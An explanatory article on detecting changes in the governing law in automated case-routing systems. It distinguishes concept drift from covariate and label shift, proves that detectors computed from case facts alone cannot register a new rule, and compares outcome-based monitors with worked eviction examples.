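# Detecting a Change in the Law: Concept Drift, Covariate Shift and Automated Case Routing

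## What changes when the law changes, and what stays the same

In automated case routing, a model trained on past cases predicts the outcome of each new case from its facts. The system issues or recommends that outcome if the case looks routine, and sends the file to a human adjudicator if it looks unusual. This arrangement relies on the law behind the past cases still governing the new ones, but courts and legislatures regularly change the law. After a court overrules a precedent, new files still look like the old ones, but the correct outcome for some of them is now the opposite. Because these files look routine, the system doesn't send them to an adjudicator, and it issues or recommends the wrong outcome.

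The facts, written X, are the information the system receives about a case, as coded fields such as the rent owed and the date of a notice, or as the text of the file. The outcome, written Y, is the correct result under the law that governs the case. Machine-learning researchers call Y the label.

### How a system chooses the cases it sends to a human

A recent example of automated case routing is the system that Saka (2026) built on 1,000 cases of the European Court of Human Rights in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*. The model scores each paragraph of the facts and combines the scores into a probability that the Court found at least one violation of the Convention. A second layer compares that probability with thresholds set using cases with known outcomes. The system clears a case by itself if only one outcome remains plausible, and sends it to a human reviewer if both outcomes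 remain plausible. With a target accuracy of 95%, the tuned system cleared 14% of the cases and got 96.8% of those right. It sent reviewers 96.3% of the cases it would otherwise have got wrong.

These figures come from 200 random splits of one body of past cases, with half used to set the thresholds and half to test them. The statistical guarantee behind the thresholds requires exchangeability, meaning roughly that the order of the cases doesn't matter. Splitting the cases at random ensures this, but a new rule breaks it because cases from before and after the ruling are no longer interchangeable. Saka lists the single jurisdiction, the sample size and the weak guarantee for the rarer no-violation cases as limitations, but not a change in the law.

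Computer scientists have studied systems that hand some cases to a human since 1970, and call the approach machine learning with a reject option. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) describe a predictor that gives an answer and a rejector that determines whether to use it. They distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot reliably recover the right answer, for instance because similar past cases went both ways, from novelty rejection, where the case is too unlike anything in the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) sets out a common rule for ambiguity, which is to hand the case over when the model's highest class probability falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces errors but gives people more work.

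Neither ground for rejection takes time into account. In the formal account that Hendrickx and colleagues give, the predictor h approximates an unknown, fixed true relationship h\* between facts and outcomes, and the rejector must find the regions where h differs from h\*. In law, a court can replace h\* in a single morning, and the rejector will still treat the regions where h agreed with the old h\* as safe. Hendrickx and colleagues do mention drift, but as one source of novel examples, which covers only changes that appear in the facts.

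Here, "input-based detector" means any alarm computed from the facts alone. This includes an alarm based on a fixed model's confidence, because the model computes that confidence from the facts.

### How the law changes

Suppose a statute allows a landlord to evict a tenant only after "giving notice", and an old precedent accepts a notice posted on the door. The highest court can overrule the precedent and require personal delivery, or narrow it to landlords who first tried to deliver the notice by hand. A court can also reinterpret the statute, reading "giving" as putting the paper into the tenant's hands, even though the text is the same and judges had read it differently for years. The legislature can amend the statute by adding the words "in person", or repeal the section. Each of these is a doctrinal change, meaning a change in the governing rule. The categories overlap, because a court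 can narrow a precedent so much that it effectively overrules it.

An amendment usually has a commencement date, and often transitional provisions that keep older cases under the older text. A ruling, by contrast, often applies to pending cases, including those of landlords who posted their notices when posting was still sufficient.

Narrowing can also make the outcome depend on a fact missing from the model's data. If the file does not record whether the landlord first tried to deliver by hand, two cases with the same recorded facts can now come out differently, and the model has no field that distinguishes them.

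A Thai case shows how an amendment can reverse the answer on identical facts. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes an insured woman who died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary. Her sister claimed the old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because the 1999 text then in force did not name siblings among the heirs. The 2015 text names them if no closer relative exists, so the same claim would succeed today.

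How often this happens is harder to establish than how often legal texts change. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the statutes cited in 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the versions current in September 2026. They found that 50.7% of the decisions cited at least one provision that lawmakers had since amended or repealed. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions in the sample go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions begin in 2016. Of the 1,031 Acts that the Thai parliament has passed since 2002, 55% amend or repeal an earlier one.

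These percentages count changed texts, but a changed text does not always change the result of a case. Akarajaradwong and colleagues sorted benchmark questions that rest on amended provisions and found that the rule itself had changed in 428 and only the wording in 331. Even a changed rule may not affect the outcome of a particular case. The 50.7% therefore overestimates the share of old decisions that would come out differently now. It also omits changes in doctrine that courts made by reinterpreting unchanged text.

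A researcher can produce the same situation artificially. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on environmental law enforcement, pairs each case with two versions of the governing provision, the original and one altered by a language model. The facts of the case stay the same, but the correct answer changes if the altered provision changes the conditions for a penalty or the range of the fine.

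### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Statistics has a compact way to describe what moved in these examples. P(X) is the mix of facts, that is, how often each kind of file arrives. P(Y|X), read as "the probability of Y given X", is the chance of each outcome for a file with given facts. Together they determine the whole pattern of cases, since

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X).

The same pattern can also be split into P(X|Y) × P(Y), where P(Y) is the overall share of each outcome and P(X|Y) describes the facts typical of cases with that outcome.

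Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same, so different cases arrive but courts decide each kind as before. Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same facts lead to a different outcome. A change in doctrine produces concept drift whenever it alters the result for facts that come before the court.

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tie these definitions to the direction of cause. In medical diagnosis, the disease is the label, and it causes the symptoms, which are the facts. Label shift fits such problems well, because an epidemic increases the number of patients without changing the symptoms of the disease. In credit-card fraud, the direction is reversed, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Adjudication resembles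 the fraud example, because the facts determine the outcome under the governing rule. For such problems, Moreno-Torres and colleagues define "concept shift", their name for concept drift, as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) unchanged. This fairly describes a court's docket just after a ruling. They rate it the hardest of the shifts that researchers had tackled.

### A worked example: the notice on the door

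In a hypothetical example, a court hears 1,000 eviction cases a month, and in 200 of them the landlord posted the notice on the tenant's door. Landlords win 90% of the posted-notice cases and 60% of the other 800. A model trained on this record predicts a win for the landlord in every posted-notice case, so it is right in 180 of the 200. It is also right in 720 of the other 800, so its accuracy is 90% in both groups. Then a higher court requires personal delivery of the notice. From that day, landlords win only 10% of the posted-notice cases. Those wins depend on circumstances missing from the coded facts, such as a tenant's admission that the landlord also handed over a copy.

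| | Cases a month | Landlord wins before | Landlord wins after | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice posted on the door | 200 | 180 | 20 | 180 | 20 |
| All other cases | 800 | 480 | 480 | 720 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 660 (66%) | 500 (50%) | 900 (90%) | 740 (74%) |

The model's accuracy falls from 90% to 74% overall, and from 90% to 10% in the posted-notice cases. The facts in the files stay the same. Of every 1,000 files, 200 still mention a notice on the door, with the same rents, arrears and dates as before. The model also gives each file the same prediction with the same confidence. An input-based detector therefore cannot detect the change, a result that the next section proves in general form. A monitor that compares predictions with decided outcomes can detect it, but the time and number of cases it needs depend on how the outcomes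 arrive.

The landlords' overall win rate drops from 66% to 50%, but the facts typical of each outcome also change, which rules out label shift. Posted-notice cases fall from 27% of the landlords' wins (180 of 660) before the ruling to 4% (20 of 500) after it, and rise from 6% to 36% of the tenants' wins. An analyst who assumed label shift would lower the model's predicted chance of a landlord win in all 1,000 cases, although the law had changed for only 200.

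By contrast, a true covariate shift occurs if a retail downturn adds 500 commercial evictions a month to the usual 1,000, with no new ruling. The new files mention shop leases, service charges and company tenants, which were rare in the model's training data. An input-based detector correctly flags these files and sends them to a human, while the model remains 90% accurate on the residential cases. If landlords win 80% of the commercial cases, their overall win rate rises from 66% to about 71% (1,060 of 1,500) without any change in the law. Either a covariate shift or a change in the law can therefore move the win rate.

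Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) point out in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* that detectors based on the distribution of the data can also make the opposite error and raise false alarms, because a shift in the data does not always harm the predictions. If the model handled commercial leases well, such a detector would raise a false alarm over the surge in them, and it would still miss the ruling, which reduced correct decisions by 160 a month.

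In practice, people respond to rulings. Landlords who hear of the new requirement will start delivering notices by hand, so the share of posted-notice cases will shrink and P(X) will change as well. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that P(X) and P(Y|X) rarely change together, and considered the problem impossible to solve when they do, whereas Bayram and colleagues write that this happens often. For law, the second view is more plausible over a year or two. But in the first weeks, when a warning would be most useful, the files come from landlords who posted their notices under the old rule, so P(X) has not had time to change.

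### Abrupt and gradual, local and full

Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, use law as their own illustration of a change in P(Y|X). When tax law changes, they observe, the attributes that mark a taxpayer as "compliant" change with it. Someone who claims the same deduction on the same income in two successive years may be compliant in the first and not in the second. They call any change in P(Y|X) "class drift". If P(X) stays the same they call it "pure class drift", which for two times t and u they write as

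P_t(Y|X) ≠ P_u(Y|X) and P_t(X) = P_u(X).

The eviction ruling causes pure class drift until landlords change their habits. Unlike Moreno-Torres and colleagues, Webb and colleagues include no condition about causes in their definitions because, they argue, in many real problems some features cause the label and others result from it.

Their taxonomy sorts drift by duration, among other things. Drift is abrupt if the change from the old stable pattern to the new one takes no longer than a limit that depends on the application, and extended if it takes longer. They define gradual drift separately, as a transition in which the pattern moves by no more than a set amount within any short window. They also define probabilistic drift, in which cases from the old and new patterns alternate and the new pattern slowly becomes the more common one.

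A ruling that takes effect at once changes the correct outcome abruptly, but trial judges may adopt it at different speeds, some within days and some only after an appeal has corrected them. The recorded decisions then show probabilistic drift, although the law changed on a single date. A line of judgments that each narrow a precedent a little further changes both the law and the record gradually. Webb and colleagues also use the term blip drift for a pattern that appears briefly before the old one returns. This would describe an appellate ruling that a higher court reverses within weeks.

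Concept drift also varies in scope. Webb and colleagues call it full-concept drift when P(Y|X) changes for all facts, and subconcept drift when P(Y|X) stays the same for at least some. Their example of subconcept drift is a new form of fraud, which changes P(Y|X) for transactions of that type but not for other frauds. Most doctrinal change is limited in this way, since a court rules on the issue before it. Here, "local drift" means concept drift confined to cases that raise one legal issue, the kind that matters most in law.

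Webb and colleagues note that the scope of a change affects how easily it can be detected. In the eviction example, 200 of 1,000 cases involve posted notice, and overall accuracy falls by 16 points. If only 20 cases in 1,000 raised the issue, and everything else were equal, accuracy would fall by just 1.6 points, from 90% to 88.4%, but the tenants in those 20 cases would be served as badly as those in the 200.

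### One term, several meanings

Researchers use these terms loosely. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, credits the phrase "concept drift" to Schlimmer and Granger (1986). Žliobaitė does not separate "real" drift, a change in P(Y|X), from "virtual" drift, a change in how the facts are distributed, arguing that the difference is not essential in practice. A 2020 survey, also titled *Learning under Concept Drift*, applies the phrase to any change in the joint distribution P(X,Y), as Webb and colleagues do. By that definition, the surge of commercial tenancies and the ruling are both concept drift.

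Writers also use other terms inconsistently. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, report that some writers use "concept shift" for abrupt changes and keep "concept drift" for continuous ones. Tasche (2023) uses "prior probability shift" as another name for label shift, while Webb and colleagues list it among the names for a change in P(Y|X). Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), which most definitions exclude. In their survey, Bayram and colleagues use "local concept drift" to mean a change in P(X) within one region of the data, which is not local drift as defined above.

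This loose terminology can mislead a court or agency, because a supplier can truthfully advertise a tool that "detects concept drift" when the tool responds only to changes in the facts. Hinder and colleagues survey drift detection without labels and state that only virtual drift comes into consideration in such settings.

Legal research has the same problem. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) trained models on Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from one period, tested them on decisions from others, and called the loss of accuracy over time temporal concept drift. Ovcharov attributes the loss to three separate sources: new legislation, evolving judicial interpretation, and outside shocks such as war. The first two can change P(Y|X), and a war also changes which disputes reach the courts. The sampling also differed between periods, because dismissals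 are scarcer in the pre-war data than in the two later sets, where each outcome has an equal share. We therefore can't tell from the fall in accuracy alone how much of it came from changes in the law. From here on, "concept drift" means only a change in P(Y|X).

### Noticing a change and recognising a case for one

The task here is to notice that the law has changed, which is easily confused with recognising a case that ought to change it. Whether the rule that produced the training outcomes still governs new cases is a question of fact, and in principle it has an answer on any given day.

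Recognising a case that ought to change the law takes legal judgement, because someone has to see that the existing rule is wrong or fits badly with circumstances its makers did not foresee. Unusual facts are an unreliable guide to such cases. In the invented example, some tenant must have taken the dispute over a posted notice to the higher court. That tenant's case was one of 200 that month with the same facts, so a novelty detector would have left it with the automated system. The case was different because of the tenant's argument, which was not among those facts. Webb and colleagues make a related distinction in statistics. They treat a single anomalous example as an outlier that belongs to anomaly detection, which they call "an entirely different topic" from drift.

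A system could do well at either task and badly at the other. A system that sent every unusual file to a judge might give the law good opportunities to develop but still apply an overruled precedent to thousands of ordinary files. Another might learn of each new ruling within an hour but never send a judge the ordinary-looking case that would have led to the next ruling.

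## Why a detector that sees only the facts cannot register a new rule

An input-based detector computes its alarm only from the file, so a ruling that does not change the file cannot affect the alarm. A short proof makes this exact and shows what extra assumption such a detector needs to detect a new rule. The assumption matters because computer scientists have published several methods that they say find concept drift without labels.

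### The proof

Suppose a system receives N files in a month, X₁ to X_N. An alarm is a function T(X₁, …, X_N) that equals 1 if the alarm rings and 0 otherwise. Its designers fixed this function, and any model whose predictions it uses, before the ruling.

Some combinations of files make the alarm ring. Let A be the set of all such combinations. In a month before the ruling, the chance of an alarm is

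P_before(T = 1) = P_before((X₁, …, X_N) ∈ A).

Now assume that the ruling changes P(Y|X) but leaves the joint distribution of the files as it was. Every set of combinations, including A, is then exactly as probable as before. A is also still the same set, because nobody has altered T. Therefore

P_after(T = 1) = P_after((X₁, …, X_N) ∈ A) = P_before((X₁, …, X_N) ∈ A) = P_before(T = 1).

This argument does not depend on the outcomes, so it holds whether the ruling reversed the result in two files or in all of them. A detector that raises an alarm in 5% of ordinary months will also raise one in 5% of the months after the ruling. It may raise one in the week of the ruling by coincidence.

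Some detectors involve chance, for instance by comparing random samples of files. T is then a function of the files and some random numbers, and the proof still holds because a ruling does not affect the random numbers. The proof also covers detectors that accumulate evidence from month to month, provided the distribution of the whole sequence of files stays the same. Collecting more files does not help, since the equality holds for every N.

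The condition applies to the files jointly, including when they arrive. Suppose a debt collector's claims used to arrive throughout the year and now arrive all at once. The year's mix of files is the same, but a detector could still pick up the clustering.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proved a graded version of this result for models that rank company shares. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of changed periods that an alarm flags and the share of unchanged periods that it leaves alone. Tossing a coin gives 50%. For any alarm computed from fixed scores of N inputs,

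balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + δ).

Here δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of inputs before and after the change, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The proof combines the standard facts that the best possible test between two distributions has a balanced accuracy of ½(1 + their distance) and that computing a score from the inputs can never increase that distance. If δ is 0, balanced accuracy cannot exceed 50%. Sanderink presents this case as a restatement of a limit that researchers on data streams already knew, and it does not depend on shares.

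### Which alarms the proof covers

The simplest input-based detectors measure how far a new file lies from the nearest training files. Others fit a density model, which estimates how probable the new file would be if it came from the same source as the training data. Both methods use only the facts in the files.

A model's confidence does not register a new rule either, although it is supposed to indicate how likely the model is to be right. A neural network usually produces it with a softmax, a formula that turns the network's raw scores for the possible outcomes into probabilities that add up to one. The same file and the same weights give the same probabilities, whatever the date. A confidence of 90% summarises how often similar files had that outcome in the training data, where outcomes were decided under the old rule. Sanderink calls such a score "regime-blind". It averages over the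 conditions in the training data and does not take the current condition as an input.

A frozen language model's stated confidence cannot register a new rule either. Its answer to "how sure are you?" depends on the text of the file, the instructions, the weights and some random sampling, and a ruling changes none of these. If the model can search for recent judgments, or if someone adds the ruling to its instructions, it receives more than the facts, and its confidence may then reflect the new rule.

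It is more disputed whether disagreement between models can reveal a new rule. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), a study of lending and fraud systems, calls such disagreement the "most promising proxy" for attacks that leave the distribution of the inputs intact. It also suggests that concept drift is a likely explanation if models start to disagree while the features stay the same. This cannot be right for fixed models. Their predictions depend only on the facts, so the rate at which they disagree stays the same if the distribution of the facts does. Disagreement can reveal a new rule only if at least one of the models has since learned from outcomes decided under that rule, and the information then comes from those outcomes.

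For the same reason, no general method can estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled files. In the eviction example, the model's accuracy on posted-notice cases fell from 90% to 10%, but any estimate computed from the files would have had the same distribution as before. A method that correctly gave 90% before the ruling would have been 80 points too high after it, and one that always gave 50% would have been off by 40 points both times.

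### Two simulations

Sanderink tested the theorem on photographs, using an image classifier that was right on 93.88% of clean ones. A second model estimated the classifier's error on each photograph, and Sanderink pooled these estimates over batches of 10,000. The first experiment used 95 batches, which were copies of the test set that other researchers had corrupted in 19 ways at five levels of severity. The pooled score had an AUROC of 0.955, meaning that a randomly chosen batch the classifier handled badly had a 95.5% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen batch it handled well. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

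In the second experiment, Sanderink kept the clean pictures and reassigned their labels at random in 95 ways. The classifier's average loss, a measure of how wrong its probabilities were, ranged from 0.458 to 16.260. The AUROC of the pooled score was exactly 0.500. Sanderink ran seven published methods for judging accuracy without labels, including average confidence, the entropy of the predictions and disagreement between two models. All seven scored 0.998 or 0.999 on the corrupted pictures and 0.500 on the relabelled ones. A calculation from the classifier's actual errors scored 1.000 on both.

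No score takes a label as input, so the 0.500 is, as Sanderink describes it, "mechanically guaranteed" and is not independent evidence for the theorem. The contrast still shows that methods which work almost perfectly on one kind of change can fail completely on another. The first experiment also shows how a test can mislead. Some of the corrupted batches were classed as concept shift because the corruption could alter what the picture showed, but it also altered the pixels, and the pooled score tracked these batches as well as it tracked the rest.

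Solozobov's experiment is closer to administrative decision-making. It uses 1,370,742 loans made through the lending platform Lending Club between 2008 and 2018, and a simple model trained on the 2008 loans to predict default. Four monitors compared each later year with 2008. One tracked the model's scores and another the borrowers' features, both using the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far cases have moved between bands of values. The third measured the average uncertainty of the predictions (entropy), and the fourth measured the largest gap between the old and new distributions of confidence (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov or KS statistic).

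Solozobov then damaged the data in three ways: by adding noise to three of the borrowers' features, by adding the same noise and also reversing some recorded outcomes, and by reversing outcomes alone. These are the readings for 2013:

| Change to the 2013 data | Score PSI | Feature PSI | Entropy | Confidence KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise in the features | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
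| Same noise, 20% of outcomes reversed | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| 25% of outcomes reversed, features untouched | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

Reversing a quarter of the outcomes changed none of the four readings in any of the ten years. Solozobov, like Sanderink, treats this lack of change as a check that no outcomes had leaked into the monitors. He reports the same pattern in a companion study of 590,540 online transactions.

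The second and third rows matter more for a real court, because the facts on its docket are always changing to some degree. They show that, for a given change in the facts, the detector's readings are the same whether or not the outcomes have changed too. The proof also gives this result, by comparing two dockets whose facts have changed identically, one under the old rule and one under the new.

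In the undamaged data, borrowers and lending standards changed so much over the decade that, from 2012 onwards, all four monitors were above their thresholds every year and the combined alert stood at "critical". An operator in 2013 would have seen that alert in all four rows of the table. A court that relied on such a system could truthfully report that the alert was active when the law changed, but it would have been active before the change too.

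### Methods that claim to track outcomes without labels

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, make the strongest claim against this conclusion, that their method can "vicariously track changes to P(Y|X)" without labelled samples. The method uses a classifier's margin, the band around the boundary between two predicted outcomes, where the classifier is least certain. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, a case x lies in the margin if |w·x + b| ≤ 1. The method keeps a running average of the share of cases in the margin. If this share moves too many standard deviations from its usual value, the method requests true labels for a batch of cases and confirms the drift only if accuracy has fallen.

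The share of cases in the margin is a function of the facts, so the proof applies to it. The labels do not reliably reveal the new rule either, because the method requests them only after the margin signals possible drift. If a ruling leaves the case files unchanged, the method is no more likely to request labels than in any other month.

The method did well in its tests because the simulated drift changed the facts. On six data sets, Sethi and Kantardzic created drift at the midpoint by swapping values among the most informative quarter of the features, for cases of one class only. Accuracy on one set of banking data fell from 83.2% to 56.2%. The method detected the change in all six. It is as if, from one day on, every rejected benefit claim arrived with the claimant's age and income in each other's fields. An overruling does not change the facts in the files waiting in a registry.

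They also tested the method on spam, phishing and network intrusion data, where its accuracy was, on average, within about 1.3 percentage points of that of a detector that received every label. This is useful for security because attackers rewrite their messages to get past the filter, so a change in what counts as an attack usually comes with a change in the facts. The method can still miss a change when the facts move. In one artificial example, all the features shifted at once and the error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the shift was away from the margin and the share of cases inside it hardly changed. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such a shift rare in practice.

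*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) uses two models. The teacher learns from labelled cases, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions from the same facts. Once both are in use, the detector monitors how often the student fails to match the teacher and raises an alarm if this rate climbs. Cerqueira and colleagues state that without labels they are "restricted to use p(X)", and they "hypothesise" that drift will disturb the match between student and teacher.

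The results on 19 data streams show when the hypothesis holds. On a stream of insect recordings with an abrupt change introduced in the features, STUDD and a detector with every label both reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement with the true labels beyond chance. On a stream of bicycle rentals, STUDD scored 0.02, the same as a model that was never updated, while the detector with labels scored 0.31. A test on the individual features raised alarms almost continuously, so the facts in the rental data had moved. That test led to a kappa of 0.33, but only by requesting labels for 98% of the stream, which amounts to constant retraining.

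Across all 19 streams, the four detectors that used labels had better average ranks for accuracy than STUDD, including one that received only half the labels, after a delay. But STUDD required fewer labels than any of them. Cerqueira and colleagues present it as a cautious method that reduces labelling, and these results support that description.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a more recent paper from American Express, presents a method that is consistent with the proof. The method splits the training data, an earlier reference period and the new data into batches. It measures the distances from training batches to reference batches and from training batches to new ones, then uses a t-test to decide whether the two sets of distances differ. The abstract says the method can "accurately detect concept drifts", but the paper defines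 concept drift as any change in P(X,Y). It later states that without labels the method can detect only a change in the facts alone, or a change in the facts and the outcome rule together. In the second case, the test responds to the part of the change that appears in the facts.

All three methods therefore depend on the facts and the outcome rule changing together. In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) find this assumption throughout the work on label-free detection and point out that nothing guarantees it. Solozobov cites a 2024 benchmark in which Lukats and colleagues found that fully unsupervised detectors missed changes in P(Y|X) unless the facts also shifted.

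A test that only changes the features can miss the problem, because a label-free detector can get a perfect score on it. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) also swaps class labels in its seven real data streams. A court or agency choosing a detector should ask for results on that kind of change.

Pham and colleagues, who worked with the telecoms company Ericsson, therefore reintroduced some labels. In their method, experts label a small sample of recent cases, at most about 1% of each window. An algorithm spreads these labels to similar cases, and a second "inspector" model is trained on the result. The detector then compares the inspector with the model in use. It still measures disagreement between models, but one of them has now been trained on information about current outcomes. In a legal setting, the experts would be adjudicators re-deciding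 a sample of the machine's cases. They would have to know about the ruling, or their labels would train the inspector on the old rule.

### When a ruling does leave traces in the files

The proof assumes that the files stay the same, which stops being true once litigants adapt to the ruling. Lawyers may also cite the new ruling in their filings. If the system receives the full text, such a citation is strong evidence of a new rule because it could not have existed earlier.

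Under Sanderink's bound, a small trace of a new rule is in principle enough for detection if the docket is large. Suppose one filing in 100 cites the new ruling and the rest look exactly as before. For a single file, δ is 0.01 and no detector can exceed a balanced accuracy of 50.5%. For 250 files, δ equals the chance that at least one contains the citation, which is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%, and the ceiling rises to about 96%.

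Few detectors would get near that ceiling. One citation hardly changes the overall distance between a long filing and the training files. A detector that looked specifically for unfamiliar citations would flag the ruling, but it would also flag every other recent judgment, and most of those do not change the outcome of routine cases. Someone would still have to read the ruling to find out whether it mattered. Even if a detector registered the change across the docket, the system might not route the right cases. If it sent only the unfamiliar-looking files to an adjudicator, it would send the 1% that cited the ruling, while the other files on the same issue, perhaps from people without lawyers, would still get the old answer.

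Traces of this kind are also unreliable from one period to the next. In Sanderink's share-price data, the pooled error scores were barely better than chance at identifying days when the model ranked shares badly, with an AUROC of about 0.55 over 1,865 trading days. Over 84 days in early 2024, when the inputs were also changing, the AUROC was 0.750. Testing the detector only on those 84 days would have made it look much better than it was.

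### The law as a missing input

So far the governing law has been part of the background. It can also be treated as a variable, L, which records the version of the law that applies to a case. The chance of an outcome for given facts at time t is then

P_t(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, L = l) × P_t(L = l|X),

where the sum runs over all versions l. The first factor is how courts decide such facts under version l. The second is the share of cases with those facts that version l governs at time t. A ruling that overturns the old version for all pending cases moves this share from 0 to 1 for the new version, and P_t(Y|X) changes although P(Y|X, L) is the same as ever. What looked like concept drift is a change in a variable that nobody gave to the model.

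Hinder and colleagues describe drift in terms of statistical independence. There is no concept drift if, once we know the facts of a case, its date does not help predict the outcome. After an overruling, the date does help, because it indicates which rule applied. If we also know L, the date no longer helps, provided that L captures everything about the law that affects the outcome.

With L among the inputs, the change in the law becomes a covariate shift, which an input-based detector can find easily. If the old version of the law governed every case before the ruling and the new one governs every case after it, the two sets of inputs do not overlap, so δ is 1 and the maximum balanced accuracy is 100%. L has to be determined for each case, not by the date of decision alone, because transitional provisions can keep two versions in force at once. It should also be specific to the legal issue,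 so that an amendment on court fees does not send every tenancy dispute to a human.

Adding the variable L does not by itself make the model's confidence useful. If all the training cases fall under one version of the law, L has the same value in all of them, and a statistical model cannot learn what difference it makes. When L changes, the model may return the old answer with the old confidence. The system therefore needs an explicit check that sends a case to an adjudicator if the training data contains no cases under the same version of the law. A language model given the text of the new rule could in principle apply it without past examples, but its reliability has to be tested.

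Somebody also has to keep L up to date. A clerk who changes the entry after reading a new judgment has already detected the change, so most of the work moves from monitoring cases to monitoring legal sources. If L contains only the text of the statute, it will change when the statute is amended but not when a judgment gives the same words a new meaning. Such a judgment changes the correct outcome while X and L stay the same, so the proof applies again.

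## How decided outcomes can reveal the change, and how many are needed

After the ruling on posted notices, the model's wrong predictions rise from 100 to 260 in every 1,000 cases. An outcome-based monitor counts these errors by comparing the predictions with decisions reached independently of the model. A detector published in 1995 already learned from decided bankruptcy cases. How soon such a monitor raises an alarm depends on what it counts, how many cases the ruling affects, and which outcomes arrive and when.

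### Alarms on the error rate

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", keeps a running score that goes up with each wrong prediction and down with each right one. Its designer chooses an error rate to tolerate, p₀, and a higher one to catch, p₁. In the eviction example these are 10% and 26%. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with a score of 0.
2. When an outcome arrives, add ln(p₁/p₀) if the prediction was wrong, or ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it was right. Here these are +0.96 and −0.20.
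3. If the score is now below 0, reset it to 0.
4. If the score has reached a threshold h, raise the alarm. Otherwise wait for the next outcome.

Before the ruling, the score tends to fall by 0.08 per case, so it stays near 0. After the ruling, it tends to rise by 0.10 per case. The reset in step 3 prevents a long period with few errors from building up a large negative score that later errors would have to cancel. A threshold of h keeps false alarms at least e^h cases apart on average. With h = 9.4, that is about 12,000 cases, or a year of this court's docket. At that threshold, the alarm for the ruling comes after roughly 90 outcomes.

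DDM, the Drift Detection Method that Gama and colleagues proposed in 2004, needs no guess at the new error rate. It tracks the error rate p since the last alarm and its standard error s, and stores their values, p_min and s_min, from the moment when p + s was lowest. It raises an alarm when p + s exceeds p_min + 3s_min. Because p is an average over all cases since the last alarm, DDM is slower to detect a change the longer the law has stayed the same. If errors arrived exactly at their average rates, it would need about 135 new outcomes after a history of 1,000 cases, but about 390 after a history of 10,000.

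ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, avoids this problem by keeping only a window of recent outcomes. It splits the window at many points and compares the error rates of the older and newer parts. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part.

An alarm from any of these three shows that the model is doing worse, but a change in the law may not be the cause. A covariate shift towards cases that the model was always more likely to get wrong also raises the error rate.

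### Why the win rate is a poor substitute

A court could more easily track the share of cases that landlords win, since this requires no record of predictions. But that share can move without any change in the law, as it did in the surge of commercial evictions, and two changes in the law can offset each other and leave the share the same.

Suppose that in 200 of the other 800 cases the tenant withheld rent because of disrepair. Landlords win 10% of these, and the model predicts a win for the tenant in all of them. In the same month as the notice ruling, a second ruling abolishes this defence, and landlords now win 90% of these cases.

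| | Cases a month | Landlord wins before | Landlord wins after both rulings | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after both rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice posted on the door | 200 | 180 | 20 | 180 | 20 |
| Rent withheld for disrepair | 200 | 20 | 180 | 180 | 20 |
| All other cases | 600 | 460 | 460 | 540 | 540 |
| Total | 1,000 | 660 (66%) | 660 (66%) | 900 (90%) | 580 (58%) |

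The win rate is still 66%, but the model now gets 320 more cases wrong each month. An error-rate alarm would detect this quickly because it compares each prediction with the outcome of the same case. If the court did not keep the predictions, it can recover them by running the unchanged model on the old files.

### Counting errors separately for each outcome

A monitor can also track the model's accuracy separately for each outcome. Recall is the share of landlord wins that the model predicted, and specificity is the share of tenant wins that it predicted. If the model's 60 errors in the "all other cases" row are split equally between landlord wins and tenant wins, recall before the rulings is 92% (610 of 660) and specificity is 85% (290 of 340). After the notice ruling alone, recall is still 90%, but specificity drops to 58%, which shows that the new errors are tenant wins that the model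 predicted as landlord wins. After both rulings, recall is 68% and specificity is 38%.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, use these two rates to separate concept drift from label shift. Recall depends only on how the model classifies cases that landlords win. Label shift changes the number of such cases but not their facts, so recall stays the same, as does specificity for the same reason. In one simulation, they cut the share of positive cases from 50% to 5% without changing the classifier. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of positive predictions that are right, fell from 0.85 to 0.36. Recall and specificity changed by less than 0.01.

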